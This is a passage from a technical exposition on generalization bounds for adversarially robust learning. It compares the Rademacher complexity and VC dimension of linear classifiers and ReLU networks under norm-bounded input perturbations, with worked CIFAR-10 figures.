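The excess is quadratic in ε because v² contains ε². The expansion requires u to be nonzero whenever v is. If some pattern makes the data cancel exactly while v ≠ 0, as in the two-example case, the excess starts out proportional to ε.

For larger ε, some |u_j| fall below v. The best classifier then puts no weight on those coordinates in A, and the formula for A becomes an overestimate. This is convenient, because together with the concavity of the square root it gives a bound for every ε:

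excess ≤ (W/n) E [ √( ‖u‖₂² + dv² ) − ‖u‖₂ ].

### The size of the excess on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Xiao and colleagues attack it with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε√d ≈ 1.74. If colour values run from 0 to 1, their root mean square is slightly above 0.5, so a typical image has an ℓ2 norm near 30.

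For linear classifiers with ℓ2-limited weights on a two-class task with balanced labels, u and v are nearly uncorrelated. Typically ‖u‖₂ is about 30√n and √d|v| is about 1.74√n, and at these sizes the bound on the relative excess is ½(1.74/30)², or 0.17%. However, the length of u varies with the signs, and shorter vectors contribute more to the excess. This variation is greatest when all images are multiples of a single image, which raises the bound to 0.63%. The linear theorem, whose attack term is proportional to ε, gave the weaker earlier bound of 5%. For images like these, the attack therefore makes almost no difference to the complexity of linear scores.

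If the data norm B stays fixed while the dimension d grows, the adversarial complexity is at least 0.354 εW√d/√n and the standard complexity is at most WB/√n. Their ratio is therefore at least 0.354 ε√d/B, which grows without limit as d increases. This comparison underlies Yin and colleagues' remark that the adversarial complexity can be larger by a whole order, depending on the data. With B = 1 and ε = 8/255, the lower bound on the ratio reaches 10 at about 811,000 dimensions. But at that point the root mean square value of a coordinate is only about 0.0011, and the attacker may change every coordinate by 28 times as much, which is enough to turn any image into any other.

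The theorem's upper bound implies that, in any dimension, an ℓ∞ attack can double the complexity only if ε is at least 1.4 times the root mean square coordinate.

For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues compare a factor of B√l/√n in their upper bound on standard complexity with (B + ε)h√(l log l)/√n in their upper bound on adversarial complexity, and note that the second is larger by definition. However, a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger complexity. At ε = 0 the two complexities are equal, yet the second factor is still h√(log l) times the first because the bounds are proved by different methods. In their bound for ℓ∞ attacks, ε is added to the largest pixel value. With ε = 8/255 and pixels up to 1, removing the attack lowers the bound by only about 3%.

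### Classes that an attack makes simpler

Yin and colleagues' result that adversarial complexity is never smaller than standard complexity depends on linearity. An attack lowers a linear classifier's scores on all examples by the same amount, so the differences between examples remain, whereas an attack on a nonlinear function can erase them.

Adversarial complexity can be smaller than standard complexity even for a single ReLU unit, which computes max(⟨w, x⟩, 0) and so never has a negative output. Suppose x = 0.5 with label +1, |w| ≤ M and ε = 1. Without an attack, the output ranges from 0 to M/2 and the complexity on this one example is M/4. The attacker can move x to 0, where every unit outputs 0, so all functions in the class have the same worst-case score and the adversarial complexity is zero. Similarly, the standard term in Awasthi and colleagues' upper bound for a ReLU unit excludes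 examples with label +1 and norm at most ε. This case matters little in practice because it requires inputs no larger than the attack.

The class of all functions sin(kx) with k ≥ π/ε is a more extreme example, and it does not depend on the size of the inputs. Each function has a period of at most 2ε, so the interval from x − ε to x + ε contains a full period. The attacker can therefore reach a point where the score is −1, whatever x and its label are. Since every function in the class has this same worst-case score everywhere, the adversarial complexity is zero.

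The standard complexity of this class can be as large as 1, the maximum for functions with values between −1 and 1. If no input is a rational linear combination of the others, then by Kronecker's theorem, for any pattern of signs, some frequency k brings all the values sin(kx_i) arbitrarily close to that pattern, so the class can fit pure noise when there is no attack. Under the attack, the robust generalization gap is exactly zero, but only because every function in the class fails on every example.

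A realistic network class contains both smooth and rapidly oscillating functions. The attack makes the oscillating functions alike, but it can also separate smooth functions that agreed on the unperturbed data. We can't know which effect is larger without more information about the class.

### What happens to the VC dimension

The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of points on which a class can produce every possible pattern of errors under attack, rather than every possible labeling as in the ordinary VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues showed in 2018 that the two dimensions are equal for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers with a threshold. Part of the reason is that, for a positively labeled point, the attack replaces the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b with ⟨w, x⟩ + b − ε‖w‖₁, which defines another halfspace with a different threshold. The VC dimension depends only on the signs of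 scores, so the sizes of these shifts don't affect it, although they produce the attack term in the Rademacher complexity.

Cullina and colleagues also proved that, for other classes and attacks, the adversarial VC dimension can be larger or smaller than the standard one. In a simple example where it is smaller, the inputs are strings of d bits, and the attacker may flip up to d − 1 bits. The attacker can then turn a string x into any string except the one with every bit flipped. A classifier withstands the attack at x only if it gives all the strings within the attacker's reach the correct label for x. Given three strings with the same label, no classifier can withstand the attack at exactly two of them, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most 2. For linear threshold functions it is exactly 2, although their VC dimension without an attack is d + 1. The result for halfspaces does not carry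 over because two bit strings differ in at most d positions, whereas points in ordinary space can be arbitrarily far apart.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, let the attacker replace any input with any other. The class of all functions on an infinite set has infinite VC dimension, but against this attacker every nonconstant function fails everywhere. Only the two constant functions are worth considering, and a single example is enough to choose between them. The attack also reduces the Rademacher complexity of the losses from ½ to at most √(2 log 3 / n), or 0.0066 for n = 50,000, because it leaves only three different loss functions.

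They also construct a class whose VC dimension rises under attack from at most 1 to at least m, for any chosen m. They place m points so far apart that their attack balls do not overlap. For each subset of the points, they define a function that equals −1 at one hidden location in the ball of each point in the subset and +1 everywhere else. No two functions equal −1 at the same location, so the class has VC dimension at most 1. If all m points have the label +1, every function classifies them correctly without an attack, and the complexity of the losses on this sample is zero. An attacker who knows the function moves each point in its subset to the hidden location in that point's ball. Every pattern of errors on the m points then occurs for some function, so the complexity of the losses is ½.

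The construction needs about 2^(m−1) hidden locations in each ball. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) shows that if the attacker has at most k options at each point, the VC dimension grows by a factor of at most order log k. For k ≈ 2^(m−1) this factor is about m, so the construction is close to the worst possible. The bound is not much help for images, because with 8-bit colour values and ε = 8/255, the attacker has up to 17 options for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, and log₂ k can reach about 12,600.

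The increase in VC dimension also depends on rare, hidden locations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a class of the same kind under a weaker requirement that lets a function fail on a small share of the perturbations around each point. The VC dimension exceeds m in the worst case, when no failures are allowed, but falls to 1 once the permitted share is large enough to cover the hidden locations.

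Montasser and colleagues use their construction to build a class with VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner, meaning one that must return a function from the class, fails. They take 3m points and keep only the functions with hidden locations in exactly m of the balls. The data come from 2m of the points, chosen at random and all labeled +1, so some function in the class is perfectly robust on them. A learner that sees m examples must return a function that fails at m points, and it cannot tell which unseen points are among the 2m. On average, at least half of the m failures fall among the 2m points, so the expected robust error is at least ¼, and the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine such classes for all values of m into a single class for which no amount of data is enough for a proper learner.

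The constant function +1 has no robust errors on these data, but it isn't in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension and every attack, some improper learner, which may output a function outside the class, succeeds. Their learner trains several functions from the class on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. The number of examples it needs may be exponential in the ordinary VC dimension but does not depend on the attack. A large adversarial complexity can therefore rule out guarantees for methods that choose a function from the class, even when robust learning is possible outside it.

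## Input dimension in bounds for deep networks

For linear classifiers with ℓ2-bounded weights, an ℓ∞ attack introduces an unavoidable factor of √d into the adversarial complexity, where d is the input dimension. The same factor applies to deep networks because they can represent linear classifiers, and both lower bounds discussed here use this fact. The upper bounds for networks also contain √d, but they depend on the dimension in other ways that neither lower bound matches.

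### A linear classifier inside a network

Adding functions to a class cannot lower its complexity, because the supremum then runs over more functions. The same is true of adversarial complexity, since each function's worst-case score depends only on that function. A lower bound on the complexity of any subset of a network class is therefore also a lower bound for the whole class.

Yin and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks with a single output whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. Let X be the matrix with the training inputs as its columns. For an ℓ∞ attack they prove that, for some constant c > 0, every dataset satisfies

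Rad_S(F̃) ≥ c r ( ‖X‖_F / n + ε√(d/n) ).

If every input has ℓ2 norm B, then ‖X‖_F = B√n and the right-hand side becomes c r (B + ε√d)/√n.

The proof uses a lemma from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's 2017 work on unattacked networks that the class contains every linear function ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2. A single ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, but two units with opposite weights can recover them because t = ρ(t) − ρ(−t), where ρ is the ReLU function. A two-layer network therefore computes ⟨w, x⟩ exactly if its first matrix has the rows w and −w and its second matrix is (1, −1). The first matrix has spectral norm √2‖w‖₂ and the second has √2. Their product is 2‖w‖₂, which explains the factor 2 in the bound ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2.

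Each extra layer can pass on the two hidden values through a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1 and so leaves the product of the layers' spectral norms unchanged. The ReLUs also leave the values unchanged because neither is negative. The network therefore gives the same output as the linear classifier at every input, including every point the attacker can reach, so the two have the same worst-case scores. Applying the linear theorem with W = r/2 completes the proof, and the constants derived earlier for that theorem give c = 1/(8√2) ≈ 0.088.

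### Frobenius norms and depth

Xiao and colleagues limit the Frobenius norm of the jth matrix to M_j. Their lower bound, described in the opening section, holds for some activation function and some dataset. The proof uses the identity activation, so the network is a product of matrices. The first matrix has w as its top row, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ M_1, and zeros elsewhere. Each later matrix has M_j in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The output is M_l ⋯ M_2⟨w, x⟩, so the class contains every linear function whose ℓ2 norm is at most the norm product M_1 ⋯ M_l, without the factor 2.

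The theorem in the main text gives a lower bound of order (B + ε) M_1⋯M_l/√n. The proof in the appendix ends with a stronger bound, which also has the factor

max{ 1, d^(1/2−1/p) }.

This factor is 1 for attacks with p ≤ 2 and √d for ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem is correct without it, but for the ℓ∞ attacks in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the proof gives a bound 55 times larger than the one the theorem states.

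The same factor appears in their upper bound, where it converts the size of an attacked input from the ℓp norm to the ℓ2 norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, B is the largest coordinate of any input, and an input's ℓ2 norm can be √d times as large. The lower bound uses inputs whose coordinates all have the same size, for which the conversion is exact, so the two bounds agree on this factor in the worst case. The conversion is a little loose for real images. With pixel values up to 1, it bounds the ℓ2 norm of an attacked CIFAR-10 image by about 57, while a typical image and its perturbation together reach about 32.

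A theorem about identity activations does not settle the case of ReLUs, and the two-unit construction gives a weak result for them. Each middle layer is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has Frobenius norm √2 and so contributes a factor of √2. With the first and last layers included, the product of the Frobenius norms is 2^(l/2)‖w‖₂. The construction therefore yields only linear functions of norm at most M_1⋯M_l/2^(l/2), which loses a factor of 32 for ten layers and 1,024 for twenty.

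### A chain of single ReLU units

The loss disappears if we don't require one network to compute a linear function. If we use the matrices from Xiao and colleagues' proof with ReLU activations, the first ReLU turns ⟨w, x⟩ into ρ(⟨w, x⟩), and the later ones change nothing because their inputs are never negative. The entry in the last matrix may have either sign, so with W = M_1⋯M_l, a ReLU network of any depth l ≥ 2 can compute either ρ(⟨w, x⟩) or −ρ(⟨w, x⟩) for every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W.

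Now pair the function ρ(⟨w, x⟩) with −ρ(⟨−w, x⟩). Without an attack they add up to ⟨w, x⟩. Under attack, let e = ε‖w‖_{p*} be the amount by which the attacker can lower a linear score. For an example with label +1, the worst-case scores of the pair are

ρ(⟨w, x⟩ − e) and −ρ(e − ⟨w, x⟩).

These add up to ⟨w, x⟩ − e for label +1 and −⟨w, x⟩ − e for label −1, which are the linear classifier's worst-case scores. The sums match them exactly because the same perturbation is the worst one for both functions.

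For any pattern of random signs, the largest signed sum over linear classifiers is thus at most the largest over the first kind of ReLU function plus the largest over the second. Neither of these can exceed the largest signed sum over the whole network class. Averaging over the signs gives

Rad_S(F̃_network) ≥ ½ Rad_S(F̃_linear),

where the linear class has ℓ2 limit M_1⋯M_l. This holds for every dataset, every depth from two upwards and every ℓp attack. It extends Xiao and colleagues' lower bound from identity activations to ReLUs at a cost of a factor 2, whatever the depth. For ℓ∞ attacks it also contains Yin and colleagues' bound with the same constant, since all the matrices in the chain have rank one and their spectral and Frobenius norms coincide.

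Awasthi and colleagues study the single ReLU unit in its own right and prove upper and lower bounds that depend on the data. We can get a lower bound of this type by fixing a direction q with ‖q‖₂ = 1 and varying only the length of w = cq, with 0 ≤ c ≤ W. The worst-case score of example i is then c g_i, where

g_i = y_i ρ( ⟨q, x_i⟩ − y_i ε‖q‖_{p*} ).

The best c is W if Σ σ_i g_i is positive and 0 otherwise. Khintchine's inequality then gives a complexity of at least

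(W / (2√2 n)) √( Σ g_i² ).

The labels matter in this formula because the attack shrinks |g_i| for a positive example, possibly to zero, and usually enlarges it for a negative one. If no input has a negative coordinate, as with ordinary pixel values, and half the labels are −1, then choosing q with all entries equal to 1/√d makes |g_i| at least ε√d for every negative example under an ℓ∞ attack. The complexity of one ReLU unit is then at least ¼Wε√d/√n. Conversely, by the contraction inequality, a single unit's adversarial complexity never exceeds that of the linear class with the same limit on w, because the unit's worst-case score is the linear worst-case score passed through a function with slope at most 1.

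The result for every dataset requires the negative sign in the last layer. The previous section described a single ReLU unit whose adversarial complexity is zero on the example x = 0.5 with label +1 and ε = 1. A network that can also output −ρ(wx) has worst-case scores between −1.5M and 0 on this example, where M now bounds the product of all the weights. Its adversarial complexity is 0.75M, the same as for linear classifiers. An attack can therefore reduce the complexity of a single unit to zero without doing so for a network class that contains it.

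### What the lower bounds leave open

Yin and colleagues contrast their result with Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's upper bound for unattacked networks, in which the dimension appears explicitly only inside a logarithm. The comparison is inexact because the older bound also limits the sum of the ℓ2 norms of each weight matrix's rows, whereas the class in Yin and colleagues' lower bound limits only the product of spectral norms. In the chain of single units, however, each matrix has only one nonzero row, so the sum of the row norms equals the spectral norm. The chain therefore belongs to the older bound's class whenever the limits on these sums are at least as large as the spectral limits, and the factor √d is then necessary for that class too.

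How much the input dimension d matters depends on the data, as it does for linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10 images, the attack term ε√d makes up only about 5% of the sum B + ε√d in the lower bound.

Yin and colleagues describe their theorem as a bound on the class of adversarial losses, but it applies to the class of worst-case scores. This difference matters because, for linear classifiers, a guarantee on the robust generalization gap needs √d only inside a logarithm. The same argument covers single ReLU units, whose losses are Lipschitz functions of the attacked linear scores. Embedding linear classifiers or single ReLU units in a network therefore cannot show that a bound on the network's robust gap needs the factor √d. A proof would have to use functions for which the attack's effect varies less predictably from example to example.

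### A second √d from covering the attack

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, prove an upper bound that applies to deep networks and many kinds of attack. Their method replaces the continuous set of perturbations with a finite grid. If the loss changes at a rate of at most λ as the perturbation changes, and every perturbation is within ζ/(2λ) of a grid point, then the largest loss on the grid is within ζ/2 of the worst-case loss. The method then replaces each training example with one example per grid point. Two networks whose losses differ by at most ζ/2 on this enlarged sample have worst-case losses that differ by at most ζ. Covering bounds for unattacked networks therefore apply, because the losses on the enlarged sample don't involve a maximum over perturbations.

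The drawback is the size of the enlarged sample, although it enters the final bound only through the square root of its logarithm. A grid with ten values for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates has 10^3,072 points. Using such a grid for each of 50,000 images raises the natural logarithm of the sample size from 10.8 to about 7,084, and its square root from 3.3 to 84. In general, the number of grid points is exponential in the input dimension d, so this step contributes a factor of √d.

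For an ℓ∞ attack on a network with spectral norm limits s_j, the resulting bound on the robust generalization gap is, apart from confidence terms and constants,

( l (B + ε√d) / (γ√n) ) · s_1⋯s_l · √( Σ a_j²/s_j² ) · Λ,

where B limits the ℓ2 norm of the inputs and a_j limits another norm of each weight matrix, apparently the Frobenius norm. The grid enters through Λ, which is log n times the square root of a logarithm containing the term (6ελn/γ)^d.

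Mustafa and colleagues attribute the √d next to ε to the mismatch between the norms of the input and the attack, and the √d in Λ to the complexity of the set of perturbations. For an ℓ2 attack, the first factor would disappear but the second would remain.

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) puts the excess over the standard bound at √(ld) or more. The additional √l comes from λ, which contains the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per layer. The factor √l therefore requires spectral norms that stay above 1, because layers with norm 1 add nothing to the sum. Even with larger norms, the effect of depth may be modest. Nine later layers with norm 2 add 6.2 to the logarithm, while a sample of 50,000 adds 10.8. The factor √d does not need this condition. It disappears only when the attack is extremely small, with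 ε below about γ/(6λn), because a single grid point is then enough.

Above that radius, Λ multiplies the whole bound, including the part due to the unattacked inputs. So a weak attack can raise the bound by a factor of order √d, even though an attack of the same size hardly changes the complexity of linear classifiers on image data.

The grid factor is unnecessary for linear classifiers. The method gives them a bound of order d, but the linear theorem shows that the correct order is √d. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge this difference and explain that linear classifiers have a formula for the worst-case score, so there is no need to cover the perturbations. Deep networks have no such formula, so the linear case alone does not show whether their bounds need the second √d.

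The factor is smaller for attacks with fewer degrees of freedom, because their grid has fewer points. Mustafa and colleagues also treat attacks that use a 2 × 2 matrix to rotate or shear an image. Ten values for each of the four entries give only 10,000 grid points, and the square root of the logarithm rises from 3.3 to 4.5 rather than to 84. The bound for these attacks depends on the number of pixels only through logarithms and the norms of the data and the weights. Mustafa and colleagues suggest projecting inputs to a lower dimension to get a similar reduction for ordinary attacks.

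### Avoiding the grid

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues removed the grid by constructing a cover of the weight matrices that works for all attacked inputs at once. Their main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma. A matrix whose absolute entries sum to a is a weighted average of matrices with a single nonzero entry ±a. Drawing k of these at random, with the weights as probabilities, and averaging them gives an approximation with an expected squared Frobenius error of at most a²/k. There are at most (2dh)^k such averages for a matrix with h rows and d columns, so the logarithm of the cover's size depends on the dimension only through ln(2dh).

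The published definition of the cover is slightly too weak for the proof. It allows the approximating matrix to depend on the input, but the attacked input may depend on the approximating network, which makes the choice circular. Measuring the matrix error in the Frobenius norm, as above, fixes this. If W′ approximates W, their outputs differ by at most ‖W − W′‖_F‖X‖_F for every X, and the cover stays the same size.

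The resulting bound has the same factor B + ε√d and otherwise contains the dimension only in logarithms, but it measures the weights in the entrywise ℓ1 norm, which can grow with the dimension when the weights are dense. The bound also includes ε√d for a linear classifier whose only nonzero weight is a 1 on a single pixel, although an ℓ∞ attack lowers its scores by only ε. The lower bounds justify a factor of √d when the ℓ2 norm of the weights is bounded, but they do not justify multiplying √d by an ℓ1 norm.

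The paper concludes that its bound is strictly tighter than Mustafa and colleagues', but it states their bound with a (2,1) group norm, which is at least as large as the Frobenius norm. If they meant the Frobenius norm, the conclusion does not hold for all weights. When all the weights in a first layer with h_1 rows have equal magnitude, the layer's ℓ1 norm is √(h_1d) times its Frobenius norm. For a wide layer, this factor can outweigh the factor of √(ld) saved by avoiding the grid.

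The 2026 bound from Xiao and colleagues avoids both the grid and the ℓ1 norm, but its covering argument depends on the number of weights in the network. The first layer has h_1d weights, so the bound contains another factor of at least √(h_1d). For ℓ∞ attacks, the three bounds depend on the input dimension d as follows, where B is the largest ℓ2 norm of an input and B_∞ is the largest coordinate.

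| Upper bound | Norms of the weights | Size of attacked inputs | Further dependence on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2022 | Spectral and apparently Frobenius | B + ε√d | √d from the grid |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | Spectral and entrywise ℓ1 | B + ε√d | Logarithmic, but dense rows have large ℓ1 norms |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Frobenius | √d (B_∞ + ε) | √d from the number of first-layer weights |

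The lower bounds match the third column when the weights have ℓ2-type limits, but they match no entry in the last column. For networks with dense first-layer weights and only a Frobenius-norm limit on each matrix, all three upper bounds exceed the lower bounds by at least another factor of √d. The embedding argument cannot close this gap because it uses linear functions, which can be bounded without the extra factor.

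With an ℓ1 limit on the first layer, even the √d next to ε may be avoidable. Yin and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, but only for a surrogate loss, an efficiently computable upper bound on the attacked loss. The surrogate, based on work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, lowers every margin by a penalty computed from the weights alone. Since the penalty is the same for all examples, it adds at most its largest value divided by √n to the complexity, as with ε‖w‖₁ for linear classifiers. The attack term is then 2εb_1b_2/(γ√n), where b_1 limits the entrywise ℓ1 norm of the first matrix and b_2 the sum of the row norms of the second. The theorem bounds the robust error on new data in terms of the surrogate loss on the training data. It does not bound the robust generalization gap, because the surrogate loss on the training data can be much larger than the true attacked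 loss.

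## Width and depth: where upper and lower bounds part

The lower bounds for deep networks with Frobenius-norm limits grow with the product of the weight norms and with the size of the attacked inputs, but not separately with width or depth. The upper bounds under attack also grow with depth, and with width either explicitly or through the norm used to measure the weights. Without an attack, some upper bounds do not depend on width, but an attack disrupts their proof.

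### Removing one layer at a time

For unattacked ReLU networks with one output and Frobenius-norm limits M_1, …, M_l, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove

Rad_S(F) ≤ (1 + √(2l ln 2)) · B M_1⋯M_l / √n.

For ten layers the factor in brackets is about 4.7, whatever the width.

The proof removes the layers one by one, starting with the last. If g is the rest of the network, the last matrix can raise the signed sum to at most M_l times the length of the vector Σ σ_i ρ(g(x_i)). The fixed Frobenius norm of the matrix below it is divided among that matrix's rows. The squared length is a sum over rows, each weighted by the row's squared norm, so it is largest when a single row has the entire norm. The bound therefore doesn't depend on width, since a layer with a thousand units fits noise no better than a layer with one.

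Removing each ReLU layer multiplies the bound by 2, which led to a factor of 2^l in earlier work. Golowich and colleagues apply the same steps to the exponential of the signed sum and take the logarithm at the end. This turns 2^l into an added term of l ln 2, which contributes only √l to the bound after they choose the best scale for the exponent.

### Why the argument fails under attack

An attacked input depends on every layer of the network, so the last weight can change what enters the first layer. For example, for the network vρ(x) with x = 1, label +1 and ε = 0.5, the attacker moves x to 0.5 if v = 1 and to 1.5 if v = −1.

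Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that both standard methods fail because the attacker chooses inputs against the full network. The first method removes the last layer, but the inputs to the remaining layers still depend on it. The second, the covering method of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), covers each layer's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, but the attacker's inputs change with the network.

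Letting each input move freely within its attack ball would remove the dependence but make the bound useless. For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 attack, each input could move to match its own random sign. This would add εW to the complexity for every n, whereas the true attack term shrinks as 1/√n.

Xiao and colleagues instead compare two networks at a single point, the intermediate adversarial example from the opening section. Let f̃(x) and g̃(x) be the worst-case scores of two continuous functions at an example with label +1. Then some point x̄ within the attack radius satisfies

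|f̃(x) − g̃(x)| ≤ |f(x̄) − g(x̄)|.

The argument given there for linear functions works unchanged for any two continuous functions.

The point x̄ depends on all the weights of both networks, and we know only that it lies within the attack radius. A cover must therefore be accurate at every such point.

### Covering the weight matrices

A cover of the weight matrices themselves meets this requirement. Let B̃ be the largest ℓ2 norm of an attacked input, which is B + ε for an ℓ2 attack, and let Q = M_1⋯M_l · B̃. Every score in the class has absolute value at most Q.

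We replace the matrices of a network one at a time with nearby matrices from the cover. Replacing W_j with W_j′ changes the output by at most (Q/M_j)‖W_j − W_j′‖_F at any attacked input. To keep the total change within ζ, we let each replacement change the output by at most ζ/l.

A matrix with h_j rows and h_{j−1} columns is a point in a space of h_j h_{j−1} dimensions. Covering a ball of radius M_j in this space to accuracy δ takes at most (3M_j/δ)^(h_j h_{j−1}) points. If the network has P weights in total, the logarithm of the size of the whole cover is at most P ln(3lQ/ζ). Dudley's integral takes the square root of this logarithm, and for a loss with slope at most 1 Xiao and colleagues obtain

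Rad_S(H̃) ≤ 24 Q √( P ln(3l) / n ).

Since P is at most lh², the bound for attacks with p ≤ 2 is of order (B + ε) h √(l log l) M_1⋯M_l / √n. The factor h is the square root of the number of weights in one layer, and √l comes from adding up the layers.

The upper bound is weak for networks with more weights than examples. A network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and one output has about 4.2 million weights. With 50,000 examples, the upper bound is 326Q, but the complexity of the scores cannot exceed Q because no score exceeds Q. It would take about 5.3 billion examples to bring the upper bound below Q. The lower bound is of order Q/√n, so the true complexity of the scores exceeds it by a factor of at most order √n, whatever the network's width or depth. For 50,000 examples, √n is about 224.

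The same argument can give better results. Each step depends only on how far a matrix can stretch a vector, so the theorem also holds with spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms, and the 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues quotes an earlier version in that form. For classes with Frobenius-norm limits, we can also reduce the width factor. If we measure the accuracy of the cover in the spectral norm, a standard result called the dual Sudakov inequality shows that the logarithm of the number of matrices needed for layer j is at most of order hM_j²/δ². With δ = M_jζ/(lQ), the total over all layers is of order hl³Q²/ζ², and Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order

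Q √h · l^(3/2) · ln n / √n.

This has the same width factor, up to logarithms, as a bound on the robust error that Xiao, Sun and Luo proved in 2023 by a PAC-Bayesian argument, which studies the effect of random changes to the weights. As *S2O* (2026) quotes it, their bound contains

l √(h ln(lh)) · s_1⋯s_l · √( Σ ‖W_j‖_F² / s_j² ),

where s_j is the spectral norm of W_j. With Frobenius limits, the product of the last two factors is at most √l · M_1⋯M_l. Ignoring logarithms, √h · l^(3/2) is smaller than h√l whenever h exceeds l², as it does in most networks.

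Counting the weights more precisely does not help much. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives covers that are accurate at all inputs at once and so apply to adversarial losses. The exponent in their size is apparently the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Each ReLU unit accounts for one redundant parameter, because we can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Subtracting h from about h² parameters does not change the order of the width factor.

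### One hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of h units. They limit the norm of each unit's incoming weights to W and the sum of the absolute output weights to Λ. With ℓ2 norms for the weights and an ℓp attack, their bound for ReLU units is

Rad_S(F̃) ≤ ( WΛ D (B + ε) / √n ) · ( 1 + √( d(h + 1) ln 36 ) ),

where B is measured in the attack norm and D = max{1, d^(1/2−1/p)}.

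For ReLU units, this class is the same as the one with Frobenius limits M_1M_2 = WΛ, because rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights turns one description into the other. The bound can therefore be compared directly with the parameter-counting bound. Both contain √(hd), but Xiao and colleagues call theirs strictly tighter because they attribute an extra factor of √(log n) to the bound of Awasthi and colleagues. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues has ln 36 instead of log n, although a later passage in their paper has log(9n). For 50,000 examples, the constants make the older bound about 17 times smaller with ln 36 and about 9 times smaller with log(9n).

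Awasthi and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces √(dh) with the data-dependent quantity C√Π. Each attacked example turns some hidden units on and others off, and examples with the same pattern form a group. Π is the largest possible number of groups, and C is the number of different groupings that the class can produce. They sketch a way to bound Π under further assumptions, but C can be very large. For example, if the images have no negative pixel values, rotating a single unit's weights from all negative to all positive turns the unit on for one image after another. This produces about n/2 different groupings, and with C = n/2 the bound exceeds the largest possible score.

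A sampling argument shows that the bound does not need a width factor for networks with one hidden layer. If k of the hidden units are drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute output weights, and averaged with the right signs and scale, the average approximates the network. Its expected largest error over all inputs of norm up to B̃ is at most 4WΛB̃/√k. The proof uses symmetrization and contraction with the usual roles reversed, so that the hidden units are the sample and the inputs index the functions.

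With Q = WΛB̃, a network of any width is therefore within ζ/2 of a network with about 64Q²/ζ² units, at attacked inputs too. We can now cover the weights of the smaller network. The logarithm of the size of this cover is of order (dQ²/ζ²) ln(Q/ζ), and Dudley's integral gives, for some constant C′,

Rad_S(F̃) ≤ C′ Q √(d/n) · (ln n)^(3/2).

For 50,000 examples, the logarithmic factor is about 36, which equals √h at a width of about 1,300 units, so the bound is no improvement for moderate widths. However, it shows that the width factor in the two earlier bounds is unnecessary. For an ℓ2 attack, the upper and lower bounds now differ only by √d and logarithmic factors.

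### Norms that hide the width

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues reduced the explicit dependence on width to a logarithm for networks of any depth. As described in the previous section, they approximate each weight matrix with an average of matrices that have a single nonzero entry, using Maurey's lemma. If s_j limits the spectral norm of layer j and a_j its entrywise ℓ1 norm, their bound on the complexity is, apart from logarithms and the slope of the loss,

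( B̃ / √n ) · s_1⋯s_l · ( Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The exponents come from dividing the permitted error among the layers. If layer j contributes a share δ_j of the error, its log covering number is proportional to (a_j/s_j)²/δ_j². The sum over layers is smallest when δ_j is proportional to (a_j/s_j)^(2/3).

If all layers have the same ratio a/s, the last factor is l^(3/2) · a/s. Each layer then receives a share 1/l of the error, which multiplies the logarithm of its cover size by l², so the l layers together contribute l³ before we take the square root. Parameter counting gives only √(l log l), because there the logarithm of the cover size grows with ln(1/δ) rather than 1/δ².

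The bound has no explicit width factor, but the ratio a/s can contain one. We compare two h × h matrices, ignoring that the last layer usually has fewer rows. The first has a single nonzero entry of 1, so its spectral, Frobenius and ℓ1 norms are all 1. The second is orthogonal, so its spectral norm is also 1, but its entries are all ±1/√h, so its Frobenius norm is √h and its ℓ1 norm is h^(3/2).

For each bound, the table lists the factor that multiplies B̃/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the factor's value when h = 1,024 and l = 10.

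| Bound | Single nonzero entry | Dense orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, Frobenius norms (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) | h√l ≈ 3,200 | h^(l/2+1) √l ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Parameter count, spectral norms | h√l ≈ 3,200 | h√l ≈ 3,200 |
| Sparse approximation (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) | l^(3/2) ≈ 32 | h^(3/2) l^(3/2) ≈ 1,000,000 |
| PAC-Bayesian, 2023 | √h l^(3/2) ≈ 1,000 | h l^(3/2) ≈ 32,000 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, no attack | l^(3/2) ≈ 32 | h l^(3/2) ≈ 32,000 |
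| Golowich and colleagues, no attack | √l ≈ 3 | h^(l/2) √l ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Sparse approximation gives the smallest bound under attack for the single-entry matrices. For the orthogonal matrices, its hidden width factor of h^(3/2) is larger than the explicit factor of h from counting parameters with spectral norms. In both cases, every network's scores are at most B̃, which corresponds to an entry of √n, or 224 for 50,000 examples. For the dense matrices, all four bounds under attack are larger than this entry.

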